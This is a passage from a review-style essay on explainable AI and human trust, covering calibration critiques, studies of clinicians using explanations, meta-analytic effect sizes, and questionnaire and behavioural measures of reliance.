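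Researchers who do define trust may not use their definition. According to Benk and colleagues, Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on decisions made with AI advice and found that researchers had borrowed definitions of trust from the social sciences without properly building them into their experiments. For example, a researcher might quote Mayer and colleagues on vulnerability and then ask volunteers to label pictures for a fixed fee. The volunteers have nothing to lose if the system is wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure trust by that definition.

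Trust is nevertheless a very common aim. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them at universities, about a recent project in which they had used XAI. Twenty said they had wanted to enhance trust. Asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, only four respondents mentioned a user study. Eight had not checked at all, and five of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, which suggests that the explanations were plausible but not that they were faithful. Some of the twenty may have measured trust separately, since the question was about correctness. But *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a similar pattern, as seen by the organisers of a 2023 workshop on practical uses of XAI. Authors often justified new methods as "increasing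 user trust", but the organisers saw very few real demonstrations and received surprisingly few papers on applications.

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem arose because researchers developed methods before agreeing on what an explanation is for or how to tell a good one from a bad one. Of the 617 papers they counted, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what explainability requires. LIME, for example, requires someone to choose how quickly the weight πₓ falls as inputs become less like x, but it is unclear which aspect of the explanation this choice should control. Practitioners also get little help in choosing between methods. The 34 people in the survey had used 40 different methods, and more of them chose a method because it was easy to implement or popular than because rigorous research supported it.

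Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning also began with methods and still lacks much of its theory. They answer that deep learning researchers could see they were making progress because their models' predictions kept improving on shared benchmarks, while XAI researchers have no such signal. This answer seems right about trust. Unless researchers specify which users should trust a system more, and in which cases, two teams can both report that their explanations improve trust when one has made its users more cautious and the other has made them more compliant. The position paper's checklist for future work gives "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim. A claim that radiologists with heat maps reject more of a system's wrong answers would be specific enough to test.

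### Using the psychology of trust

Researchers were studying explanations well before LIME. Miller and colleagues note that researchers considered explanation important in the 1980s and 1990s, when many AI programs were expert systems, which reasoned from rules supplied by specialists. Later work tied explanations to the psychology of trust. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, studied an online shopping assistant that asked customers what they needed and then recommended a product. They measured customers' belief in the assistant's competence, benevolence and integrity, which correspond to the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. When customers used explanations of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, their belief in its competence and benevolence rose. Explanations of why it asked its questions raised belief in its benevolence.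 Guidance on trade-offs, such as paying more for a better feature, raised belief in its integrity.

This is very close to the research that critics say the field leaves out. It also shows that some explanations can affect what people think of a system's purpose, which a heat map can hardly do. A customer who learns why a shopping assistant asks for her budget has some reason to think it is designed to help her. But she may think so even if the shop designed it to sell her the most expensive camera, so a stronger belief in the assistant's benevolence is not necessarily justified.

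Wang and Benbasat worked in information systems, not machine learning, and research of this kind has not always passed between the two fields. Rong and colleagues found that the references in their 97 papers included many to algorithms but only a few to work on human cognition or psychology. They also repeat an earlier observation that XAI has developed separately in different research communities. In the 2017 reading list, five of the 17 on-topic items cited relevant research on how people explain things, and only one of the five built on it. LIME scored zero on this measure. Miller and colleagues did not criticise Ribeiro and colleagues for this, who had run a series of experiments and worked out for themselves how people judge explanations. But Miller and colleagues doubted that most researchers could do the same, and thought it more sensible to start from what psychologists had already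 found.

Researchers who measure trust in AI seem more familiar with the psychology of trust. Of the 1,156 articles in the review by Benk and colleagues, about a quarter cite Lee and See, 14.5% cite Mayer and colleagues, and 12.1% cite Hoff and Bashir. The model by Mayer and colleagues received little attention in this literature before 2012 but had become the third most cited work by 2021.

However, a paper can cite a model of trust in a single line. *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the review, for which the team also read a selection of articles closely. Most of these articles developed no theoretical model or hypothesis about trust, many included no model of trust at all, and their discussions of trust were typically brief. This limits what readers can learn from them. Suppose that a heat map raises doctors' ratings of trust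 by half a point. Without a hypothesis about what the map changes, and measures that test it, nobody can tell whether the doctors now think the system is more accurate, think better of its makers, or just like the look of the screen. The same map might have a different effect at another hospital, and the study would not show why.

Citing Lee and See more often might not help much. Benk and colleagues point out that Lee and See were concerned with workplace automation, such as autopilots and navigation systems, where misplaced trust can lead to disaster. Researchers now apply the same ideas to self-driving cars, chatbots and writing tools. Benk and colleagues argue that researchers should work out which parts of the older models fit which kinds of AI, and should say so when a study is only exploratory. The evidence on who trusts AI, and why, is also narrow, since 80.5% of the 1,156 articles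 came from rich Western countries. Hoff and Bashir listed culture among the sources of a person's tendency to trust machines, so results from those countries may not apply elsewhere.

The 2017 paper is mostly about the psychology of explanation, which is a separate subject from the psychology of trust. Miller and colleagues stress that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A doctor who asks why a scan was labelled "malignant" probably wants to know why it wasn't labelled "benign". A heat map that colours the whole lump doesn't answer her if a benign lump would have produced the same patch, but one that highlights the lump's ragged edge might. People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes rather than list them all, and they tend to judge it more by its usefulness and relevance than by how likely the cause is to be true.

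Some of these findings could help designers correct a user's trust, but they could also help designers raise it when they shouldn't. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones, and suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful for establishing trust, if that is the main goal. But a designer who followed this advice without checking that the explanation was faithful to the system could leave out the scanner's mark because it made the explanation messy, and the doctor would trust the system more for a worse reason.

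### Too much attention to trust

In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis and colleagues (2020) argue that XAI researchers have concentrated on trust at the expense of sound experiments, and urge them to measure how useful explanations are. For the doctor, this would mean counting missed cancers and needless biopsies with and without the heat map, rather than asking how she feels about the system. The advice is attractive because a claim that an explanation reduces errors can turn out to be false, while almost any change in trust can be called a success if nobody has said how much trust is right.

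Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that experiments should test whether explanations help people with a task, not whether people find them satisfying or plausible. They even allow that an explanation may not need to be faithful if the user only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map, which marks random punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would pass such a test.

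Trust still matters when researchers measure usefulness. Doctors won't use a system they don't trust, even if it is excellent. If an experiment found that explanations didn't help, the experimenter would want to know whether doctors had ignored them or had followed them and made mistakes. Average results can also look good when trust is misplaced, for example when a doctor accepts every answer from a system that is usually right.

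In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol also object to trust calibration, which aims for trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, at least as a general standard. They imagine a hiker at a fork in an unfamiliar trail, in thick fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees to shelter under, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. This would count as a success in a standard experiment, because the hiker trusted an accurate tool and relied on correct advice.

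Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only if three conditions hold. First, somebody has to know the right answer, or there is nothing to compare the advice with. A hiker at a fork can check on a map which path is shorter, but nobody there can know which one will prevent an injury. Second, the standard for judging the system has to stay the same while people use it. An AI system's advice can change what its users believe and want, and so help change the standard they judge it by. Third, the decision has to have a fixed form, with known goals, options and possible outcomes, so that the only question left is whether to accept the system's recommendation. The hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear or turn back, but the tool offered neither option.

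Benk and Sokol base this argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, people know all the possible outcomes, and they may also know the probabilities, as in a gamble, or be able to find them out. In a large-world problem, some of the outcomes or even the facts of the present situation are unknown, and further study cannot reveal them. Leonard Savage, who developed much of the standard theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory outside small worlds. Benk and Sokol think researchers on trust calibration often do something similar by turning a large-world problem from medicine, law or finance into a series of separate recommendations with known answers. The researchers do this because they could not score the results otherwise.

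On this view, deciding whether to trust an AI system is only one part of a larger decision. The doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy. Before that, she has to settle how to choose, for instance by following a guideline, asking a colleague or delegating the question to the system. She may also have to find out what the patient wants and which treatments are possible. Calibration helps her judge the system as a delegate, but it doesn't help her judge whether delegating is a good idea or whether she is asking the right question.

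Defenders of calibration can reply that it only needs a more exact definition. Benk and Sokol discuss a proposal by Guo and colleagues (2024) to base the study of reliance on statistical decision theory, which assumes that the costs and benefits of each outcome are known and compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker. A simple case with the doctor shows how this might work. Suppose that a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and let p be the probability of cancer given everything on her screen. She should order the biopsy when

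50p > 1 − p

that is, whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. A researcher who knows p for each scan can work out the best possible decisions and measure how far the doctor falls short of them, with and without an explanation. This would be a real improvement on asking her to rate her trust. It would also expose a system that was right about most scans but led her to skip biopsies at a probability of 5%.

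Benk and Sokol answer that the method works only because someone has already settled the decision problem, including the figure of 50. They also discuss a paper by Hullman and colleagues (2025), which found that experiments on decisions made with AI often leave the decision problem underspecified. Hullman and colleagues think that studies without a defined measure of good and bad outcomes can describe what people do but can't rigorously establish whether they decided well. Benk and Sokol agree that the problem is often underspecified, but reply that requiring such a measure would exclude the decisions of most interest, because people often can't list the outcomes in advance or say how much each one matters.

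The hiker example is not entirely convincing. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the tool kept its contract, which was to find the shorter path. The hiker mistook advice about distance for advice about safety. Someone who understood what the tool was good for would not have done that, so a defender could still describe the case as badly calibrated trust. This reply is weaker when people don't yet know what they want from a system, or change their minds as they use it.

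Benk and Sokol also have no ready way to score how well people structured a decision or whether they chose a suitable strategy, which are the criteria they prefer. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, however sound the reasoning behind it. Their paper presents an argument and no experiment. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant or that calibration is useless for small-world problems.

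Reading a breast scan is fairly close to a small-world problem. The label is either right or wrong, and for patients who have a biopsy, a laboratory can usually establish which. An experimenter can therefore count how often the doctor accepts good and bad advice. When a doctor and a 90-year-old patient are deciding whether to operate on a slow-growing tumour, however, no laboratory result can show that they chose correctly, and the patient's wishes may change as she talks it over. An explanation might still help them think about the operation, but nobody could measure that help by counting correct answers.

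## Whether explanations raise trust

Researchers often assume that explanations raise trust. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected seventeen quotations that connect the two. Five are cautious, mostly because they refer to "appropriate" trust. The other twelve state more or less plainly that explanations increase trust or that people need them in order to trust. Kästner and colleagues call this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis and define it as "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as the doctor who uses it.

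There is a sensible argument that explanations raise trust. If the doctor learns how the system arrived at "malignant", and this fits her idea of how to read a scan, she has a reason to trust it that she didn't have before. Kästner and colleagues point out three ways this can fail. She may already trust the system completely, so no explanation could raise her trust further. The explanation may expose a fault, such as reliance on the scanner's mark, and lower her trust. Or she may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system, so her trust may not change.

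### Early experiments

Kästner and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations failed to raise trust or lowered it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied an online course in which students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to see their grade alone, with a description of the adjustment, or with both the description and all the original figures. The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and he averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

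Overall, the amount of information made no significant difference. It seemed to matter to disappointed learners, those whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. Their average trust was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the description and 2.77 with all the figures. Kizilcec suggests that people who get the result they expected have little reason to study an explanation, while disappointed people look for a justification. A fair procedure provides one, but the original grades may confuse them or remind them of what they are unhappy about.

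Kästner and colleagues summarise this as too much information eroding trust, but that was true only of the disappointed learners. The six groups were also small, averaging about 17 people each. Kizilcec tested the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, which disappeared among those who saw the description. This was partly because satisfied learners who saw the description had lower trust (3.70) than those who saw only the grade (4.18). The description also told learners that the algorithm corrected for bias, which they could not check, so any resulting trust was not necessarily warranted.

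Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used both a group without explanations and a group with placebo explanations, the two comparisons that most user studies lack. They asked people to find offensive tweets with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw only its answers. Others also saw four highlighted words per tweet, which were either the words that had mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random. After excluding people who failed an attention check or did not finish, Papenmeier and colleagues had 286 participants, whose average answers to a trust questionnaire were:

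| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Highlights did not raise reported trust in any of the classifiers, although reported trust did not always match behavior. Accuracy affected trust much more than highlights did. Random highlights, but not faithful ones, lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, which made three or four mistakes in each set of 15 tweets.

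The lower trust in the 97% classifier is harder to explain with the three reasons Kästner and colleagues give. People who already trust a system completely can't trust it more, but that doesn't explain why they would trust it less, and this classifier had very few faults for an explanation to expose. Papenmeier and colleagues think people expected it to reason as they would and were put off when the highlights reflected statistical associations. If so, a faithful explanation can make a good system look faulty. The participants' suspicion may still have been reasonable, since a classifier that uses odd cues could fail on a different set of tweets. Highlighting four words also explains very little, and Papenmeier and colleagues call for research on richer explanations.

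### The average effect

Kästner and colleagues suggested a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, as a good starting point for finding out when explanations fail. Atf and Lewis later published one on the link between explainability and trust. They kept 90 studies from 1,305 records and estimated an average correlation of 0.196 (confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies.

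Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The same correlation looks larger when expressed as a difference between two groups. Suppose half the doctors in a large trial see explanations and half do not. With a correlation of 0.196, a randomly chosen doctor who saw explanations would trust the system more than a randomly chosen doctor who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

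The average also conceals large differences between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies and the rest is chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations, called tau², at 0.009. With a standard error of about 0.011 for the average, the true correlation in a new setting should usually fall within

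0.196 ± 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.011²)

or between about 0.01 and 0.38. The confidence interval is much narrower because it describes only how precisely Atf and Lewis know the average. A hospital that adds heat maps to its software could therefore see almost no change in trust or a substantial one. At the top of the range, the doctor with explanations would be the more trusting of the two about 72 times in 100. This calculation assumes that the true correlations follow a bell curve, so it could miss a minority of settings where explanations lower trust.

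Atf and Lewis describe the effect inconsistently in their meta-analysis, calling it "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. They later give the correlation as 0.194, which is small by the usual rules of thumb. These inconsistencies hardly affect the conclusion, but the choice of studies might. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust qualitatively, for example through interviews, and it isn't obvious how to turn an interview into a correlation.

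Atf and Lewis also combine results from very different study designs. Experiments that randomly give explanations to some users can show whether the explanations change trust, but surveys that ask people how explainable and how trustworthy they find a system can't, because people who like a system may rate it highly on both. If many of the 90 results come from surveys, the average could overstate the effect of adding an explanation. On the other hand, they leave out the emotional side of trust, so they may have missed some of the effect of systems that explain themselves in a warm, conversational way.

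### Studies of clinicians

Doctors have more at stake than people labelling tweets, and they know enough to question an explanation. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* and found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. In five studies, explanations raised trust, and in three they had no clear effect. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust depending on factors such as the type of explanation.

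A count like this weights every study equally. One of the three studies without a clear effect had only two physicians, and one of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. In another positive study, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found the AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This finding has the same problem as the surveys that may be in the meta-analysis. In a third, about 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. That is encouraging, but people are not very good at judging what changed their minds.

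One of the larger studies gave 223 physicians X-rays with or without marks explaining the AI's advice, and found that the marks had little or no effect on trust. Physicians without specialist training in radiology diagnosed more accurately with the marks even though they did not trust the advice more, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed the benefit.

Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies. All ten measured trust mainly as a belief about the system's competence or clarity, and only two also looked at emotion. Like critics of XAI, they remark on a "notable absence of psychologists" in this research, although they list psychology among the disciplines behind the X-ray study.

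A newer review covers far more studies and has more favourable results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease.

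This evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it appears. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. Twenty used a type of design with no comparison condition, so they can't show that the explanations raised trust. The study that Ud Din and colleagues consider the most rigorous can't show this either, because every participant saw an explanation of some kind. It randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactuals or one of two kinds of feature attribution, and counterfactuals earned the most trust. The participants were also not experts.

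The two exceptions fit the reasons that Kästner and colleagues give. Ten radiologists trusted the system less after seeing heat maps that located lesions poorly on prostate scans, which exposed a fault in either the system or the maps. In the other case, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses. Their trust did not change, and they found the explanations harder to understand as the detail grew.

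Researchers disagree on which explanations raise trust most. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants rated whether explanations had increased their trust, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. Feature attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. This is the reverse of the result with 118 non-experts, perhaps because clinicians judge explanations differently, or because the two teams explained different systems and asked different questions. Results outside medicine are also mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, and explanations raised trust in only some of them.

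How well people feel they understand an AI system may affect their trust more than the type of explanation they receive. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visual explanations of an AI system's decisions, with or without text written by a language model. The text raised their reported trust by 0.255, of which 0.239 was statistically attributable to their feeling that they understood the system better. The text had no other detectable effect on trust. The analysis can't rule out that trust came first and made people feel they understood.

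People are also poor judges of how well they understand. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI system's outputs. If doctors' trust depends on how well they feel they understand, a fluent explanation could raise it without teaching them anything. This is one reason not to treat more trust as the aim, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) accordingly reports a rate of "false trust" alongside accuracy.

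### More trust without better calibration

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system to give doctors explanations they could check. It distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the mark, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it. Its explanation names the features, outlines them in the image and shows whether the evidence for them is strong.

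The 116 clinicians who completed the study, nearly all of them dermatologists, each diagnosed a set of 15 images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. In the last two rounds, they also rated their trust in each AI diagnosis from 1 to 10.

Trust rose by an average of 17.5% when the explanations appeared, a statistically significant increase. This figure seems to be an average of percentage changes on individual images, which exaggerates gains. If one doctor's trust rises from 2 to 4 (a gain of 100%) and another's falls from 4 to 2 (a loss of 50%), the average change is a gain of 25%, although their combined trust is unchanged. Chanda and colleagues' average scores for the two rounds imply a rise from about 6.7 to just under 7.0, or roughly a quarter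 of a point. Familiarity may explain some of that rise, because the explanations always came last and the images were the same each time.

A rise in trust improves calibration only if trust rises more where the system is more reliable. Chanda and colleagues adjusted the system's confidence scores to reflect how reliable its predictions were, and doctors could see from the explanations whether the evidence was strong. Well-calibrated doctors should have trusted the uncertain diagnoses less. In the second round, when doctors could not see the system's confidence, average trust was 6.74 for confident diagnoses and 6.67 for uncertain ones. In the third round, with explanations, the figures were 6.95 and 6.96. The explanations therefore raised trust in uncertain diagnoses at least as much as in confident ones, which suggests that they did not improve calibration.

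Trust depended far more on whether the doctors agreed with the AI. Across both rounds, trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. Psychologists in Denmark who tried a tool for choosing treatments judged it similarly.

Agreement does carry some information. Working alone, the clinicians were right about 66% of the time, and the system was right about 81% of the time in its own test. Suppose that their mistakes were unrelated. When they agreed, the system would be right in about 89% of cases:

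(0.66 × 0.81) / (0.66 × 0.81 + 0.34 × 0.19) ≈ 0.89

When the doctor and the AI disagreed, the AI would still be right in about 69% of cases and the doctor in 31%. So doctors had good reason to trust the system less when it disagreed with them, but even more reason to doubt themselves. The real figures would differ, because people and AI systems often find the same images difficult, and because the doctors in the study had seen the AI's advice before settling on a diagnosis.

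Doctors' trust was slightly higher when the explanations resembled their own reasons, at least for melanoma. When doctor and system both diagnosed melanoma, the correlation between trust and the overlap in their reasons was 0.23. For moles, the correlation was slightly negative, possibly because the system often gave a reason that many doctors did not accept.

The extra trust came with little improvement in diagnostic accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the explanation, doctors agreed with the AI in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, they agreed with it in 67.9% of cases, up from 63%. This last increase was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that explanations made doctors accept more bad advice, but it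 also gives no sign that they helped doctors reject it.

A follow-up with eye-tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find that dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. Its system was somewhat better than the first study's and showed only its most confident explanation. The dermatologists also only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their trust or confidence. Such explanations may well be useful, but the rise in trust in the first study was not evidence of this.

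### Building trustworthy systems first

Kästner and colleagues respond to the weak link between explanations and trust by proposing a different goal. A company may want doctors to trust its product whether or not it works, and explanations may not help with that. Legislators and the public presumably want reliable systems to receive the trust they deserve. For this purpose, Kästner and colleagues argue, developers should give priority to making a system trustworthy. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if

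(a) it works properly in that context, and

(b) the person would be justified in believing (a) if she came to believe it.

To work properly, a system may have to do more than meet its written requirements. A hiring system, for instance, has to be fair even if nobody asked for fairness. Under condition (b), the same cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

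They give practical, moral and long-term reasons for this priority. Designers can largely control whether a system works and what evidence comes with it, but trust also depends on advertising, past experience and, for a doctor, what colleagues think. An untrustworthy system does harm if people trust it and is of little use if they don't, so a racist system for assessing defendants is worse than a fair one that judges ignore. Trust that rests on a working system should last because the system will disappoint people less often.

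The tweet experiment supports the practical and long-term arguments. Making the classifier more accurate raised trust by up to a full point, which no explanation did. But the participants had already labelled the same tweets themselves, so they could spot the classifier's mistakes at once. A doctor who sends a patient home with a missed cancer may not find out for a year or more. When feedback is that slow, users may not learn to trust a good system from its performance, and they may keep trusting a bad one.

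The moral argument is convincing when comparing good systems with bad ones, but it is less useful to a hospital that already has a good one. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 in their normal work. The system was very accurate, yet the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues don't establish whether the physicians distrusted the system or didn't need it. If they distrusted it, giving them a reason to use it would probably have helped patients more than making it even more accurate.

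An accurate explanation can help satisfy condition (b), because it can help the doctor understand the system and so justify her belief that it works. Kästner and colleagues stress that this claim is theoretical, because experiments can show what people believe but not whether their beliefs are justified. The claim still depends partly on facts about people. A heat map doesn't justify the doctor's belief if she can't interpret it, and only testing it with doctors can show whether they can.

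Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, on which justification depends on the reasons available to the person. A doctor who sees a convincing but unfaithful heat map cannot tell that it is unfaithful, so she may well be justified in trusting the system. If the system also happened to work, it would count as trustworthy to her partly because of a false explanation. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that the system's real capability cause the trust. Kästner and colleagues do write that accurate explanations provide the justification, but their definition does not require accuracy.

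Even a faithful heat map may be an indirect way to satisfy condition (b). If the doctor wants to know whether the system works at her hospital, she would learn more from a good test on several thousand of the hospital's own scans than from explanations of a few dozen answers. Explanations are more useful for judging single answers, which the definition doesn't cover. A dermatologist might be justified in trusting the melanoma system overall, but it was still wrong about nearly one image in five.

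## How trust and reliance are measured

An experimenter can test whether heat maps change a doctor's trust in an AI system by asking her how much she trusts it or by observing whether she follows its advice. The two methods can give different results, and how often she follows the advice doesn't show whether she was right to follow it.

### Questionnaires

The trust questionnaire that researchers use most often for AI was designed for automated systems in general. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000, before LIME existed. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven of them express trust, for instance that the system is reliable, and five express suspicion, for instance that it is deceptive. To get a single score, researchers reverse the five suspicion ratings and average all twelve.

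This scoring treats distrust as low trust. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then fill in the questionnaire. The answers fitted two dimensions, trust and distrust, rather than one, although negative wording may account for part of the split.

A single score can also hide the kind of user that Visser and colleagues want explanations to support. A doctor who trusts the system but watches it closely might give all twelve statements a 6. After the reversal, she scores about 4.3, close to the 4.0 of a doctor who has no opinion and answers 4 throughout.

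Other scales are much shorter or narrower. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes one that measures only whether people trust the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. It also warns that some scales fit only the experiment they were written for. The newer Trust in Explainable AI scale contains one negative statement, "I am wary of the AI". Some researchers recommend leaving it out because answers to the remaining statements are more consistent with one another, but the scale then has no statement about distrust.

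Internal consistency is a weak test of a trust questionnaire. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured trust with four statements, including that the AI provides reliable support (ability, in Mayer and colleagues' terms) and that it keeps the user's best interests in mind (benevolence). The four had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. They may have answered all four from one general impression, and alpha doesn't measure whether they would act on it.

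### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the system's. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a doctor and the system both label a scan "malignant", the doctor may have followed the system's advice or reached the same answer alone.

Many experimenters therefore ask for a decision before the advice and another after it, a procedure they borrowed from psychological research on how people take advice from one another. They can then calculate the switch fraction:

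switch fraction = decisions switched to the system's answer / decisions that first differed from it

For numerical estimates, researchers measure how far the advice pulled someone:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the system advises 50%, and she settles on 45%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so its weight is 15/20, or 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction inverted, which would give infinite weight to ignored advice.) *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in pathology, divides the shift by the sum of the shift and the remaining distance to the advice. This also gives 0.75 here, but the result stays below 1 if someone overshoots the advice.

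None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. A doctor who switches to every wrong answer can have the same switch fraction as one who switches to every right answer.

### When reported trust and behaviour differ

People who say they would rely on a system tend to follow its advice more, but the correlation is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people agreed with its advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Self-reported reliance had a lower correlation, 0.26, with how often people used the AI's explanations. People who used the underlying evidence more reported less reliance.

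Explanations can raise trust scores on a questionnaire without measurably changing behaviour. *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a public transport assistant in virtual reality, and only some of them saw explanations. Explanations significantly raised explicit trust, measured by questionnaire, but not implicit trust, inferred from behaviour. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they would have concluded that the explanations succeeded in raising trust. However, with only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

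In a more recent experiment, reported trust fell but behaviour did not measurably change. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits a language model's answers, and the papers behind them, into separate claims. The interface shows which claims in an answer the papers support and which claims in the papers the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and an ordinary interface with links to source passages for the other.

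Average trust in the language model, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.22 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted the words that each participant had added, deleted or replaced, ignoring minor words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (word edits / number of words in the longer version)

A participant who changed nothing would score 1. The averages were 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

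Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Learning the new interface may have taken attention away from editing. Its openness may have made the whole tool seem trustworthy even as people grew warier of the language model. Or it may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that the effects cancelled out. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. The participants were also unpaid volunteers with about 20 minutes per task, which may have discouraged heavy editing.

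The measure may explain part of the result. If a researcher spots and deletes an eight-word false claim from a draft with 150 counted words, her reliance score is 1 − 8/150, or about 0.95, even though she did what the interface was meant to help her do. Someone who rewrote every sentence for style but kept the false claim would score much lower. So the experiment shows only that people didn't rewrite more of the text, not that they went on accepting bad text.

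In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to switch to correct advice but had no detectable effect on the trust they reported.

### Telling right advice from wrong

To measure appropriate reliance, an experimenter has to know which advice was right. The most direct measures are two error rates:

overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

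underreliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

The overreliance rate or the underreliance rate can be misleading on its own, because a doctor can score zero on either one without telling good advice from bad. A doctor who rejects all of the AI's advice has an overreliance rate of zero, and one who accepts all of it has an underreliance rate of zero.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates. Let H be the share of right advice that someone accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then

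d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). If she accepts right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero. The better she tells them apart, the higher it gets. A companion measure describes her general readiness to accept advice:

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

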